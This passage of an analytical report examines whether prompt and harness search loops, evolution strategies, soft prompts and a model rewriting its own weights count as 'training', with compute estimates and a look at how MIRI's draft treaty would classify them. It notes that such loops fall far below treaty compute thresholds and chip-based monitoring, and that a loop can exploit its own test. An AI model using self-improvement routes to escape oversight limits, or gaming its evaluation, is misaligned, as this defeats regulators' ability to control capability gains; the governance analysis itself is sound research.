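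Breadth is less simple than the table shows, because the broad effects of fine-tuning can be harmful. In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) trained a very small model to sort digits into ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it to sort in descending order. It reached 85% on the new task and fell to 0% on the old one. A new prompt, by contrast, leaves the old skill in the weights, and removing the prompt makes it available again.

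Ren and colleagues describe weight updates as slower but more stable, and harness updates as typically faster and easier to reverse. A developer who has kept the old weights can restore them at once, so the harness's advantage is that engineers can undo part of a change. They can delete one bad rule from a prompt, but a set of weights has no comparable line to delete. This advantage shrinks as a harness grows, because later code may depend on the part that needs removing.

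A person can also read a change and fail to foresee its effects. The workflow AFlow found looked harmless but was less safe than the original.

### Computing and storage

A rough estimate shows how little computing a search needs. Assume a loop of 10,000 rollouts, each involving 20,000 tokens, on a model with 100 billion active parameters (the weights it uses for any one token). Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the total is

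$$10{,}000 \times 20{,}000 \times 2 \times 10^{11} = 4 \times 10^{19}.$$

A common legal threshold for the largest training runs is 10²⁶ operations, about 2.5 million times as many.

The number of rollouts is realistic, since the harness search by Hong and colleagues took roughly 8,000. The least certain assumption is that the model processes each token only once. An agent sends its growing conversation back to the model at every step, so the assumption holds only if the software stores the earlier calculations. If the software recalculated everything at each of 50 steps, the total could be about 25 times higher, or 10²¹ operations. The estimate also leaves out the proposer and the extra work that long texts require. Even if these made the higher total ten times larger, it would still be 10,000 times below the threshold.

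A small fine-tuning run also uses far fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Training on a token takes about six operations per parameter, which covers both the forward and backward passes through the network. Reinforcement learning on the same 10,000 rollouts would take two operations per parameter to generate each token and six to learn from it, or 1.6 × 10²⁰ in total. That is four times the compute used by the search, but still about 600,000 times below 10²⁶. Low compute use therefore distinguishes a search loop from pre-training, but hardly from fine-tuning.

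The comparison can change once the system is in use. If the search produces a 2,000-token prompt, processing that prompt takes 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per call, so after 100,000 calls it has taken as many operations as the whole search. Fine-tuned weights don't add this computation. Storing the processed prompt between calls avoids much of it, and some searches make the system cheaper to run. The search for IT support roughly halved the cost per task.

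The difference in storage is larger. With a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, choosing one token takes 17 bits, so a 2,000-token prompt holds at most 34,000 bits. The 100 billion weights, at 16 bits each, hold 1.6 trillion bits, about 47 million times as many. A model that uses only some of its weights for each token holds even more. Fine-tuning can use less than this full capacity. A rank-16 LoRA update to one matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns takes about 2 million bits, roughly 60 times as many as the prompt.

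A harness with a large memory narrows the gap. The maths harness from Meta-Harness could draw on 500,000 solved problems. If each takes 500 tokens, the library holds about 4 billion bits, and the weights hold only about 400 times as many. But the harness gives the model just a few of those problems at a time, while all the active weights are used to produce every token.

These figures measure capacity, not how useful the contents are. A ten-word prompt can raise a score by 20 points if the model already learned the arithmetic in training.

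### What a prompt can make a fixed model do

Petrov and colleagues asked what a model can't do no matter how good its prompt is. Language models are transformers, networks in which each layer uses a calculation called attention. For every token, attention gives each earlier token a weight and mixes in information from those tokens in proportion to their weights.

They studied prefix-tuning, which puts a few trained vectors (lists of numbers) in front of the text at every layer. Any text prompt has an equivalent prefix, but many prefixes have no equivalent in text, so whatever a prefix can't do, a prompt can't do either. Suppose token *i* normally gives a share $A_{ij}$ of its attention to token *j*, and a one-vector prefix takes a share $a_i$ for itself. The new share is

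$$A'_{ij} = (1-a_i)\,A_{ij}.$$

If a token gives 60% of its attention to one word and 30% to another, and the prefix takes half, the shares become 30% and 15%. The first word still gets twice as much as the second, and no choice of prefix can alter that ratio. The output of the layer changes just as simply. If it was $t_i$ before, it becomes

$$t'_i = (1-a_i)\,t_i + a_i\,b,$$

where *b* is a vector that depends on the prefix but not on the text. Fine-tuning can change the ratios themselves.

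The sorting model illustrates the limit. When it sorted in ascending order, it attended to the smallest digits first. Fine-tuning reversed this pattern, but the best prefix that Petrov and colleagues could train left the pattern unchanged, and with that prefix the model scored 0% on descending order.

Prefixes did much better when the model already had the skill. In another test, a model had learned four tasks, but its input didn't indicate which one to do, so it got each right about a quarter of the time. A suitable prefix raised accuracy on any chosen task to between 90% and 98%. A prefix could also make the model combine two skills it had learned, sorting the digits and adding one to each, with 93% accuracy. But on a new task, replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs, a prefix got 0% in one comparison, while LoRA with the same number of trained parameters reached 92%.

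*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives an even simpler example. A model trained to predict flips of coins that could have any bias must now predict flips of coins that have one of only two biases. No prompt can make its predictions optimal. A prompt containing many flips can make the model predict as if the coin had one particular bias, but not as if exactly two biases were possible. Changing the weights can do more because it can alter how the model updates its predictions after each flip.

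These results come mostly from very small models, and the attention formula is exact only in the first layer, because a prefix can indirectly change attention in later layers. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that in large language models, prefix-tuning changes attention patterns substantially but still performs badly. Fixed attention may therefore not be the main reason prefix-tuning falls short of fine-tuning.

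A second theorem seems to contradict the first. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, proved that prompting is Turing-complete, which means that it can carry out any computation that a computer can. In symbols, there is one transformer Γ such that every computable function φ has a prompt π that makes Γ compute it:

$$\exists\,\Gamma\;\;\forall\,\varphi\;\;\exists\,\pi:\quad \Gamma(\pi, x) = \varphi(x)\;\text{ for every input } x.$$

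The prompt in their proof is a program for an imaginary machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Its instructions move along a tape, write a digit, or jump to another instruction depending on whether the current digit is 0 or 1. The transformer carries out the program one step at a time and writes each step down. It reads this record to work out the machine's state and what to do next. The transformer needs on the order of *t* log *t* written steps to reproduce a computation that takes an ordinary Turing machine *t* steps.

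Both theorems can be true because they concern different transformers. Qiu and colleagues chose the weights of Γ so that it would run programs, and they assumed exact arithmetic. Γ never needs a new attention pattern, just as a processor doesn't need new circuits to run new software. Petrov and colleagues start from the weights that training produced, which may lack the mechanisms a new task requires. They make a similar point about their later work, in which they found weights that let a transformer approximate any function from sequences to sequences when given the right prefix.

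A trained language model is probably somewhere in between. Unlike the small sorting model, it can follow written procedures it has never seen, but its mistakes accumulate over a long computation. How much a prompt can add therefore depends on how well the model learned to follow instructions during its earlier training.

Hsu and Lai (2026) proved in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* that an untrained one-layer attention network with almost any random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of continuous functions, given the right prompt. The prompt is a set of vectors, each encoding one example of the function's input and output. The network answers a query by averaging the examples' outputs, giving the most weight to the examples closest to the query. All the knowledge of the task is therefore in the prompt, which gets long. For the smoothest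 functions in the class, halving the guaranteed error takes about four times as many examples if the inputs vary in two dimensions, and about 64 times as many if they vary in ten.

The result shows that, in principle, task-specific behaviour needn't be in the weights. It is weak evidence about search loops in practice, because the prompt vectors don't correspond to words, so a loop that writes text couldn't produce them, and because computing the functions is far simpler than writing software.

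*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves several limits on prompts made of ordinary tokens. Finding the best prompt is NP-hard, so probably no efficient method works in every case. (This doesn't distinguish prompt search from training, because finding the best weights is also NP-hard in general.) A prompt much shorter than the required answer has little influence on the answer's later parts. If a prompt is extremely long compared with the answer, and the answer is longer than the question, the model tends to give the same answer to different questions of the same length. The paper doesn't say how long a prompt would have to be for this to happen in a real model. Yu and colleagues conclude that prompts have no scaling law, whereas adding data and parameters keeps improving trained models.

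They also derived how many examples are enough to guarantee that a prompt's score on them is close to its score in general. For a 2,000-token prompt, a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and an error of at most ten points with 95% confidence, their formula gives about 18 million examples. Prompt optimizers typically use a few hundred. The formula gives such a large number because the guarantee has to cover every possible string of 2,000 tokens, including ones that encode the answers to the test. A proposer usually writes sensible English, so far fewer examples can be enough in practice.

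None of these theorems limits a whole harness, because a harness can also run ordinary code. Prefix-tuning failed at counting repeated digits, but a few lines of Python can do it. When code can do the job, the limit is whether the proposer can write the right program. The limits on prompting still matter for jobs that need the model's judgement.

### A final ceiling and an uneven path to it

If the model stays frozen, does improvement have to level off? Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, take up this question for coding agents that keep revising their own work. (A checkpoint is a saved set of weights.) They measure quality on a scale from 0 to 1. If the starting quality is $V_0$ and round *t* adds a gain of $\eta_t$, the gains can't add up to more than the room that was left:

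$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \eta_t \le 1 - V_0.$$

An agent that starts at 0.2 can gain 0.1 at most eight times before it reaches the maximum score of 1. If the rounds continue indefinitely, the gains must eventually shrink towards zero, although a large gain can still follow a run of small ones.

This much follows from the scale alone. A training run scored from 0 to 100% can't gain ten points per round forever either, so the inequality doesn't distinguish frozen models from trained ones. To do that, Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues add two assumptions:

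- **The reachable set can grow.** Rewriting the harness can let an agent make changes that it couldn't make before, with the same weights.
- **The weights set a ceiling.** For weights *W*, there is a best quality $V^*(W)$ that the agent can't exceed with any harness the model can construct.

In their example of the first assumption, an agent can't tell whether its patches work because one test fails unpredictably. It writes a script that isolates the problem and keeps the script for later rounds. From then on, it can check patches it couldn't check before.

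Together, the assumptions imply that a system with a frozen model will eventually stop improving at or below $V^*(W)$, but its progress might almost stop before then and jump when the agent builds a new tool. Sampling more answers from an unchanged agent only explores what it can already reach. Rewriting the harness can extend that reach, but only up to $V^*(W)$, whereas updating the weights during use can raise $V^*(W)$ itself. An inspector who checks only whether the weights changed would miss a rewritten harness.

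The first assumption is plausible but hard to test. The web search tools that proposers added in Evo-Bench seem to support it, but the original agent could already run shell commands and might have reached some of the same information less directly. If so, the tools made success more likely but did not make anything new possible. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled test to distinguish these cases.

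In tests by Wang and colleagues, five attempts with the original harness solved slightly more tasks than a harness search with the same number of attempts. If the new harnesses had let the model solve many tasks it couldn't solve before, the search should have solved more.

The second assumption can fail when a harness calls a stronger model or contains a program that does the job without any model, as the ALFWorld harness did. A stronger model wrote that program, so the weights of the small model inside the harness didn't limit it. The assumption fits best when an agent edits itself without outside help. Even then, it adds something only if $V^*(W)$ is below 1, because scores can't exceed 1 anyway. $V^*(W)$ also wouldn't limit a harness that can retrain its own model. Nobody has measured $V^*(W)$ for any model, and it isn't clear how anyone could, because it covers every harness the model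 might build.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues gave an agent four rounds to fix each of 55 real software problems from SWE-bench Lite. They ran it with two Claude models, three kinds of feedback and five repetitions. Each task's score is the share of tests passed, and the table shows how much each round after the first added to the average of the tasks' best scores so far.

| Model | Second round | Third round | Fourth round |
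|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.097 | 0.036 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0.156 | 0.068 | 0.029 |

The gains shrink as the theory predicts, but they could shrink even if there were no ceiling. Tasks already solved add zeros to the average, and the remaining tasks are harder. The loop also stopped working on a task once it passed, so some later rounds never took place. More importantly, the harness stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows what happens when an agent revises its work with fixed tools, not whether better tools would have restarted progress.

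A second dataset makes the cause harder to identify. In 401 sessions of AI-assisted programming at one company, each commit (a saved set of changes) typically changed about 77% as much code as the one before. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues found a similar decline, to about 86%, in 9,395 sessions from before the company's programmers used AI tools. People also make the big changes first and polish afterwards, so this kind of slowdown isn't evidence that frozen weights limit an agent.

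They describe, but did not run, an experiment that could settle more. It would keep the model fixed and compare four harnesses on the same tasks. The first has no tools, the second can run tests, the third can also search code, and the fourth can write new tools and keep them. Each would run every round, even after a success. The main measure would be the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts, a proxy for what the agent can reach. If that share stayed flat from one harness to the next, the first assumption would fail for these harnesses. If it rose, especially within a single run of the fourth harness, checking only the weights would miss a real source of new ability.

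### The case for calling it training

Engineers also use the word "training" for methods that don't use gradients. For example, they talk about training a decision tree, which classifies things with a series of if-then questions. The algorithm picks the question that best separates the labelled examples, then repeats this within each group. The result is a list of rules that anyone can read. A prompt search that produces the rule "charges and refunds are always billing" has done something very similar with the same kind of data.

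The two methods can also substitute for each other. DSPy can put its demonstrations in a prompt or use them to fine-tune the weights, and Google's engineers could use either method for data-centre scheduling. Ren and colleagues define self-improvement as a single operation that can update either the weights or the harness. Which of these the developer updated may matter little to someone worried about what the system can do.

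### The case against

The argument against equating the two starts with the search loop's dependence on training. The loop needs a model that can already read instructions, write code and recognise most of its own mistakes, and so far only large-scale training has produced one. STOP made its improver worse when it used GPT-3.5. The prefix experiments also support this view, since prefixes could select and combine skills but couldn't supply a missing one.

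Many of the successful changes also look more like maintenance than learning, such as removing empty fields from a request, saving a document in the right folder, or listing the installed software before starting work. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) cautions that repeatedly changing a system and keeping the best version doesn't by itself establish recursive improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself.

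Search loops need a capable model to start from. This is a good reason to separate them from pre-training, but a weak one for separating them from fine-tuning, which has the same requirement. The point about maintenance is weak in the same way, because if reinforcement learning taught a model to save its files in the right folder, people would still call it training, even for such a mundane habit. A stronger reason is that fine-tuning can build new mechanisms inside the model, as it did in the sorting model, while a search loop has to write them as code or do without. This difference may hardly matter for a narrow task the model already does well, but it could be decisive for a skill that the model lacks and nobody knows how to program.

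### Is a programmer also training?

If a search loop counts as training because it has an objective, repeated updates and a lasting product that works on new cases, then ordinary software development is training too. A programmer who runs a test suite, changes some code, and keeps the change if more tests pass has all three. A limit on training would then restrict nearly everyone who writes software.

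One reply is to count only changes to AI systems. That excludes someone fixing a payroll program but still includes engineers who build agents by hand. These engineers sometimes do the job better than a search loop, as they did on TerminalBench-2.

Another reply is that only an automated process counts as training. An algorithm that derives a decision tree from data is training it, while a person who writes the same tree by hand from experience isn't. By that standard OPRO trains and a prompt engineer doesn't. The distinction works well for loops that try hundreds of variants and use only the scores. It works less well for a proposer such as Claude Code, which diagnoses failures much as an engineer would. It also gives odd results when people and agents share the work, because the final code could be identical whether an engineer approved each of an agent's 20 edits or let the agent work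 overnight and checked the outcome in the morning.

The objection shows that a definition based only on function would cover too much. It doesn't show that search loops and programmers matter equally, because a loop can test thousands of changes unattended, and its speed depends more on computing power than on the number of skilled people available. A rule could require monitoring of automated loops for that reason and still reserve the word "training" for changes to weights.

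## Cases on the border: weight edits without gradients, and gains moved into weights

Ordinary training computes gradients and changes the model's weights, while a search over prompts or harnesses does neither. Either criterion therefore classifies most methods the same way. But some methods do only one of the two, so classifying them requires deciding whether training is defined by the use of gradients or by the change to the weights.

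### Searching over the weights themselves

Evolution strategies treat weights much as a search loop treats a prompt. They try random variations, score them, and move towards the ones that did well. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, applied the method to every weight of models with up to eight billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. Make *N* = 30 copies of the model and add small random numbers to all their weights. Copy *n* has the weights θ + σε*ₙ*, where ε*ₙ* is its own random noise and σ sets the size of the noise.
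2. Run each copy on the training questions and record its reward.
3. Rescale the 30 rewards so that their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. Call the results *Zₙ*.
4. Update the original weights, using a step size α:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n.$$

Suppose there are only two copies, σ is 0.001 and α is 0.0005. A weight of 0.5000 becomes 0.5010 in one copy and 0.4990 in the other. If the first copy scores higher, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1, and the weight moves to 0.5005. The weight moves even if changing it did not contribute to the better score, but most of these accidental changes cancel out over many copies and rounds.

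The method only runs the model forwards, from input to output. It needs no backpropagation, which saves a lot of memory.

Whether it uses gradients depends on the definition. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) calls it gradient-free, while *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes it as approximating a gradient. Both are right, for a reason that Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, set out. If *R* is the reward and step 3 is left out, the average update follows

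$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon_n)\,\varepsilon_n\right] = \nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\big[R(\theta+\sigma\varepsilon)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the slope of the average reward near θ. Evolution strategies estimate this slope from trial scores instead of computing it by backpropagation. Whether a method uses backpropagation is therefore a clearer test than whether it uses gradients.

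Qiu and colleagues tested evolution strategies on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose by an average of 36.4 points across seven models, compared with 21.4 for GRPO. Ba and colleagues compared the two methods on maths and reasoning problems, using equal compute. GRPO brought larger average gains when the model had one attempt, while evolution strategies did better when it had 16 or 32 attempts and only one had to be correct.

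Researchers disagree about whether evolution strategies make a model lose its other abilities. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) reports that they do. Ba and colleagues found that other abilities mostly survived under suitable settings, and that a small share of the weight changes produced all of the gain. They attribute the earlier reports of forgetting to overfitting.

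The method can also be used where backpropagation is hard to apply. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses it to make a model's answers agree with its separate statements about whether it knows those answers, because standard backpropagation can't work across two separate inputs. The method may also extend to pre-training, though *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) finds that this takes large populations.

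### A model that edits its own weights

Evolution strategies vary the weights at random. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, had a model work out which weights to change. They used the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, an open model, and gave it a session lasting a few hours with:

- its own graded answers to 256 practice maths problems
- a Python session in which it could read and replace weights
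- 20 requests to run the weights, either to answer practice problems with and without an edit or to return hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next
- written advice on how to investigate, and a few helper functions

The software blocked gradients and optimizers. The model running the session kept its original weights and edited only the version under test. The session was a search loop in which the original model proposed candidates, each a set of weights. Fan and colleagues describe this as improvement without a harness. The edited model does answer questions without one, but the session that produced it used a fairly elaborate harness.

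In one early session, 80.5% of the practice answers had run out of tokens, while 96% of the finished ones were correct. The model therefore looked for whatever kept it from finishing. It first edited late layers, where the hidden states of finished and unfinished answers differed most, but its tests mostly showed accuracy falling. It then moved to layer 8 of 64. There it averaged the hidden states of 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and took the direction *u* from one average to the other. It changed the two matrices *W* through which the layer writes its output:

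$$W \leftarrow W - 0.05\,uu^{\top}W.$$

This removes 5% of the layer's output along *u*. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a barely statistically significant gain.

Later sessions added a safeguard. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested it on practice problems that the session couldn't use, and the model then decided whether to go ahead. Of the first eight such sessions, the model found no edit worth keeping in three, withdrew its edit after the test in two, and submitted an edit in the other three.

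| Session | Submitted edit | Gain in the check | Gain on 490 new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add 3.0 to a timing setting in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | Subtract five times the output of layer 63 along one measured direction | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 8 | Add 0.5 to the timing setting in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The session 8 edit is a simple change to the 48 layers that keep a running summary of the text. According to the model's explanation, it makes old information fade faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often. Accuracy rose from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. Most of the gain therefore probably comes from finishing more answers rather than from better mathematics.

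It makes more sense to treat the eight sessions as separate attempts, because each started from the original weights and no edit built on an earlier one. Counting withdrawals as zero, the average gain was about 1.4 points. Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy only rose over the sessions, with each submitted edit replacing the last, but three unrelated results will come out in rising order one time in six. The gain in session 8 is still too large to put down to luck, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 8.1 points.

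In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random noise. The copy then solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged model ran the repair session without information about where the damage was. It divided the largest weight by the median in each matrix it examined. The ratio was 1,397 for the damaged matrix and at most 162 for the others. The model then capped the extreme weights in the damaged matrix and in 19 healthy ones, and the copy's accuracy rose to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model.

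Capping only the damaged matrix would have brought accuracy to 55.0%, so the model diagnosed the fault better than it repaired it. The repair also helped on six sets of image problems, although the model had tested it only on text. Accuracy on those rose from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model. However, the fault was easy to find because the noise was 200 times as large as the normal spread of the weights. Noise that large was used because milder noise had hardly affected accuracy.

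Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-parameter model made no edit to its own weights, and about nine in ten of the programs it wrote crashed. The 4- and 9-billion-parameter models mostly tried random noise. The 4-billion model withdrew its edits, and the 9-billion model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges with scale. The repair results support this, but the evidence on self-improvement is weaker. Each smaller model had only one full session on its own weights, and the 27-billion-parameter model also withdrew its edit under the same token limit.

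All the sessions used only forward passes, the same operation a model uses to answer a user's question. In the later sessions, 20 requests for up to 128 answers of 4,096 tokens each come to at most about 10 million tokens, or roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ operations for a model of this size. Reading hidden states and running the proposer add to this, but the total is still far below the common legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

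These edits also make the difference in readability between weights and harnesses less clear, because an edit such as "add 0.5 to this setting in 48 layers" is as short as a rule in a prompt and as easy to undo.

### Soft prompts

Soft prompts involve gradients but leave the model's weights alone. A language model converts each token of its input into an embedding, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put extra vectors of the same kind before the input and learned their values by backpropagation. In the notation of *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026), the model receives

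$$[e_1,\ldots,e_m,\;\mathrm{Emb}(x_1),\ldots,\mathrm{Emb}(x_L)],$$

where the *x*'s are the tokens of the question and the *e*'s are the soft prompt. Backpropagation has to go through the whole model, but training adjusts only the *e*'s. Prefix-tuning does the same at every layer. A soft prompt of 20 vectors with 4,096 numbers each has about 82,000 numbers to learn, while the model's billions of weights stay fixed.

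Developers can create a soft prompt by starting from the embeddings of a written instruction and adjusting them through training. *The Geometry of Prompting* (2025) notes that soft prompts can reach values that no text can produce. Developers therefore can't read a soft prompt any more than they can read a weight update, though they can still remove it like an ordinary prompt.

Lester and colleagues found that soft prompts matched full fine-tuning once models had billions of parameters. *Scaling Down to Scale Up* (2023) puts the threshold at about 10 billion, and adds that a model with soft prompts takes more compute to run, since it has to process the extra vectors.

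Whether a soft prompt's learned vectors count as weights is debatable. On a broad definition they do, because training sets their values. LoRA's added matrices raise a similar question, but a developer can merge them into the original matrices, which changes the model's weights, while a soft prompt stays part of the input. That seems a good reason to count LoRA as a weight change and a soft prompt as something else, although both come from the same kind of optimization.

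### Alternating harness edits and weight updates

Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues (2026), in *SIA*, combined a search loop with training to improve an agent that runs on GPT-OSS-120B. After each round, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reads the agent's traces and either rewrites the harness or starts reinforcement learning, which updates the weights through LoRA. It can also choose the reinforcement learning method. It can alternate freely between harness and weight updates, but in the three reported tasks it began with the harness and turned to the weights when progress stalled.

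| Task | Start | Best with harness edits | Best with weight updates too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases (accuracy) | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% |
| Writing fast code for a graphics processor (speed score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 |
| Cleaning up gene-expression data (quality score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 |

Harness edits accounted for about two-thirds of the total gain on the legal task and four-fifths on the gene data, but almost none on the processor code, where weight updates cut the running time from 12,483 to 1,017 microseconds.

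These figures don't show that the weight updates were necessary. The experiment didn't test weight updates alone, or give the harness search the extra computing that reinforcement learning used. On the gene data, Hebbar and colleagues credit the weight updates with adding a step that rounds the results to whole numbers and removes negative ones. The harness search had never proposed this step, but it is two lines of code that anyone could have added to the harness.

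The 70.1% on the legal task is not a held-out score, because during reinforcement learning the model wrote classification programs and the system scored them on the test cases. Some of the gain may therefore be overfitting. The harness edits on this task are also hard to categorize. They built the agent around a linear classifier, a small statistical model with its own weights, so the harness search involved training a model even while GPT-OSS-120B stayed frozen.

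Hebbar and colleagues warn that a loop like theirs can exploit its test through the harness and the weights at once. The search finds harness designs that suit the current weights, the weights then adapt to that harness, and the loop optimizes both for the same score. The pair may score very well and still break when either one changes.

### Moving a harness's gains into the weights

A developer can also finish the search first and then train the model to work without the harness that the search found. DSPy does a simple form of this when it fine-tunes a model on the demonstrations it has collected. Doing this for a whole harness is harder, because the rollouts may depend on tools that the model won't have later.

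*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way around this. The goal was for Qwen3.5-9B to work in a minimal harness whose only tool runs commands.

1. Search for a specialised harness on the training tasks.
2. Turn its tools, rules and stored advice into guidance for a reviewer, GPT-5.6 Sol.
3. Have Qwen attempt the training tasks in the minimal harness. Before each of its steps takes effect, the reviewer either accepts the step or replaces it with a corrected one that uses only the tools Qwen has.
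4. Fine-tune Qwen on the accepted and corrected steps.
5. Remove the reviewer and the specialised harness.

The table gives success rates on held-out tasks, with a separately fine-tuned model for each type of work.

| System | Spreadsheets | Simulated apps | Chemistry | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, minimal harness | 31.0% | 26.8% | 12.0% | 23.3% |
| Original model, specialised harness | 39.0% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 41.7% |
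| Fine-tuned model, minimal harness | 44.0% | 58.9% | 30.0% | 44.3% |

The fine-tuned models kept the average gain from the search without the harness. Their 2.6-point lead over the specialised harness could easily be chance, since each test had only 56 to 100 items. They also used 27% to 87% fewer input tokens per task than the original model in the specialised harness. One model trained on all three types of work averaged 35.8%, so training on them together lost some of the gains.

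Chemistry kept the least of its gain after the move into the weights. Its specialised harness contained molecule-checking code and knowledge about reactions, and Ye and colleagues think that deep knowledge is harder to train into a model than habits such as inspecting a file before editing it.

Simpler ways of producing training data didn't work on the chemistry tasks. Fine-tuning Qwen on its own rollouts from the specialised harness left it at 12%. Fine-tuning it on GPT-5.6 Sol's rollouts in that harness lowered the score to 3%, because the model kept calling tools that no longer existed. Using a reviewer without the harness's guidance brought the score to only 11%, so help from a stronger model doesn't explain the 30% by itself. The gain depended on what the search had found, which ordinary fine-tuning then put into the weights.

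### The cases side by side

The two questions have different answers for evolution strategies, self-edited weights and soft prompts, so a rule based on only one question will miss some of these methods. SIA and Harness-Zero each need two rows because they combine a search with training.

| Case | Backpropagation through the model? | Model's weights changed? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, including GRPO | Yes | Yes |
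| Prompt and harness search, including GEPA | No | No |
| Evolution strategies | No, but trial scores estimate a gradient | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing its own weights | No | Yes |
| Soft prompts | Yes | No, but training sets new input vectors |
| SIA, harness edits | No | No, though one harness included a trained classifier |
| SIA, weight updates | Yes | Yes, through LoRA |
| Harness-Zero, search for a harness | No | No |
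| Harness-Zero, fine-tuning on reviewed rollouts | Yes | Yes, through LoRA |

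## How treaties, laws and company policies classify such loops

Most rules for AI developers concern changes to a model's weights or the computing that goes into them. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) finds that much of the lawmaking in the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and China assumes that developers make models more capable by pre-training them at larger scale. When Caputo wrote, in January 2025, evidence was growing that this approach was reaching its limits, and companies were turning to alternatives such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers. Pre-training has since picked up again, but a rule built on that assumption still misses improvements from other sources, including search loops.

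### A treaty that looks at parameters

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, has drafted a treaty to stop the development of such AI. The draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". This definition covers almost any method that changes parameters, which the draft describes as specifications of how information passes through a neural network, such as weights and biases.

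Evolution strategies therefore count as training, although they don't use backpropagation, and so does a session in which a model rewrites its own weights. A search over prompts or harnesses doesn't count, however much it improves the system. The draft defines an AI as a computational system that performs tasks, which is broad enough to include the harness, but changing the harness still isn't training because the harness isn't among the network's parameters.

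Soft prompts are harder to classify. They are vectors tuned by gradient descent. One lawyer could argue that they specify how information passes through the network, and another that they are part of the input.

The treaty also restricts research into the methods developers use to create frontier models, such as architectures, optimizers, data generation and training algorithms. The definition explicitly exempts methods that don't change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting". Harness code isn't prompting in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't change the parameters either, so the exemption presumably covers it too.

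AlphaEvolve's search for a Gemini tiling rule wasn't a training run and changed no weights, but it produced a faster way to train. The definition covers training methods in general, so the research limits could still apply to the project.

| Process | Training run? | Within the research limits? |
|---|---|---|
| GEPA, Meta-Harness, Darwin Gödel Machine | No | No |
| AlphaEvolve's search for a tiling rule | No | Probably |
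| Evolution strategies, self-rewritten weights | Yes | Yes |
| Soft prompts | Arguable | Arguable |
| Harness-Zero | Only the fine-tuning | Only the fine-tuning |

The treaty could still allow a process marked "yes" in the second column. MIRI's November 2025 report on the proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Smaller runs would need neither. A model that used roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ operations per session could try to rewrite its own weights about 17,000 times before reaching the lower threshold.

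By a rough estimate, a harness search of 10,000 rollouts takes 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which is 1/250 of the lower threshold of 10²². Only the most pessimistic version of that estimate reaches the threshold. Extending the definition to harness search would therefore change little unless the treaty also set a much lower threshold for it.

### Why MIRI might accept the gap

MIRI wants to keep current AI applications in use, and people who use them write prompts. A ban on improving prompts by trial and error would apply to nearly every company that has built a product on a language model, including a company whose product sorts 50 support messages.

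The draft treaty would also be hard to enforce against harness searches. According to the report, verification is practical because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and frontier development needs thousands of them. A harness search needs very few, and someone who rents a model over the internet needs none of their own. The treaty's monitoring applies to clusters with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s can perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at their rated speed, so they could finish the search's 4 × 10¹⁹ operations in about 42 minutes. Real workloads run well below the rated speed, but even at a tenth of it the search would take about seven hours.

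The gap also matters less if fixed weights set a low limit on what any harness can do, because the treaty would then let people approach that limit but not raise it.

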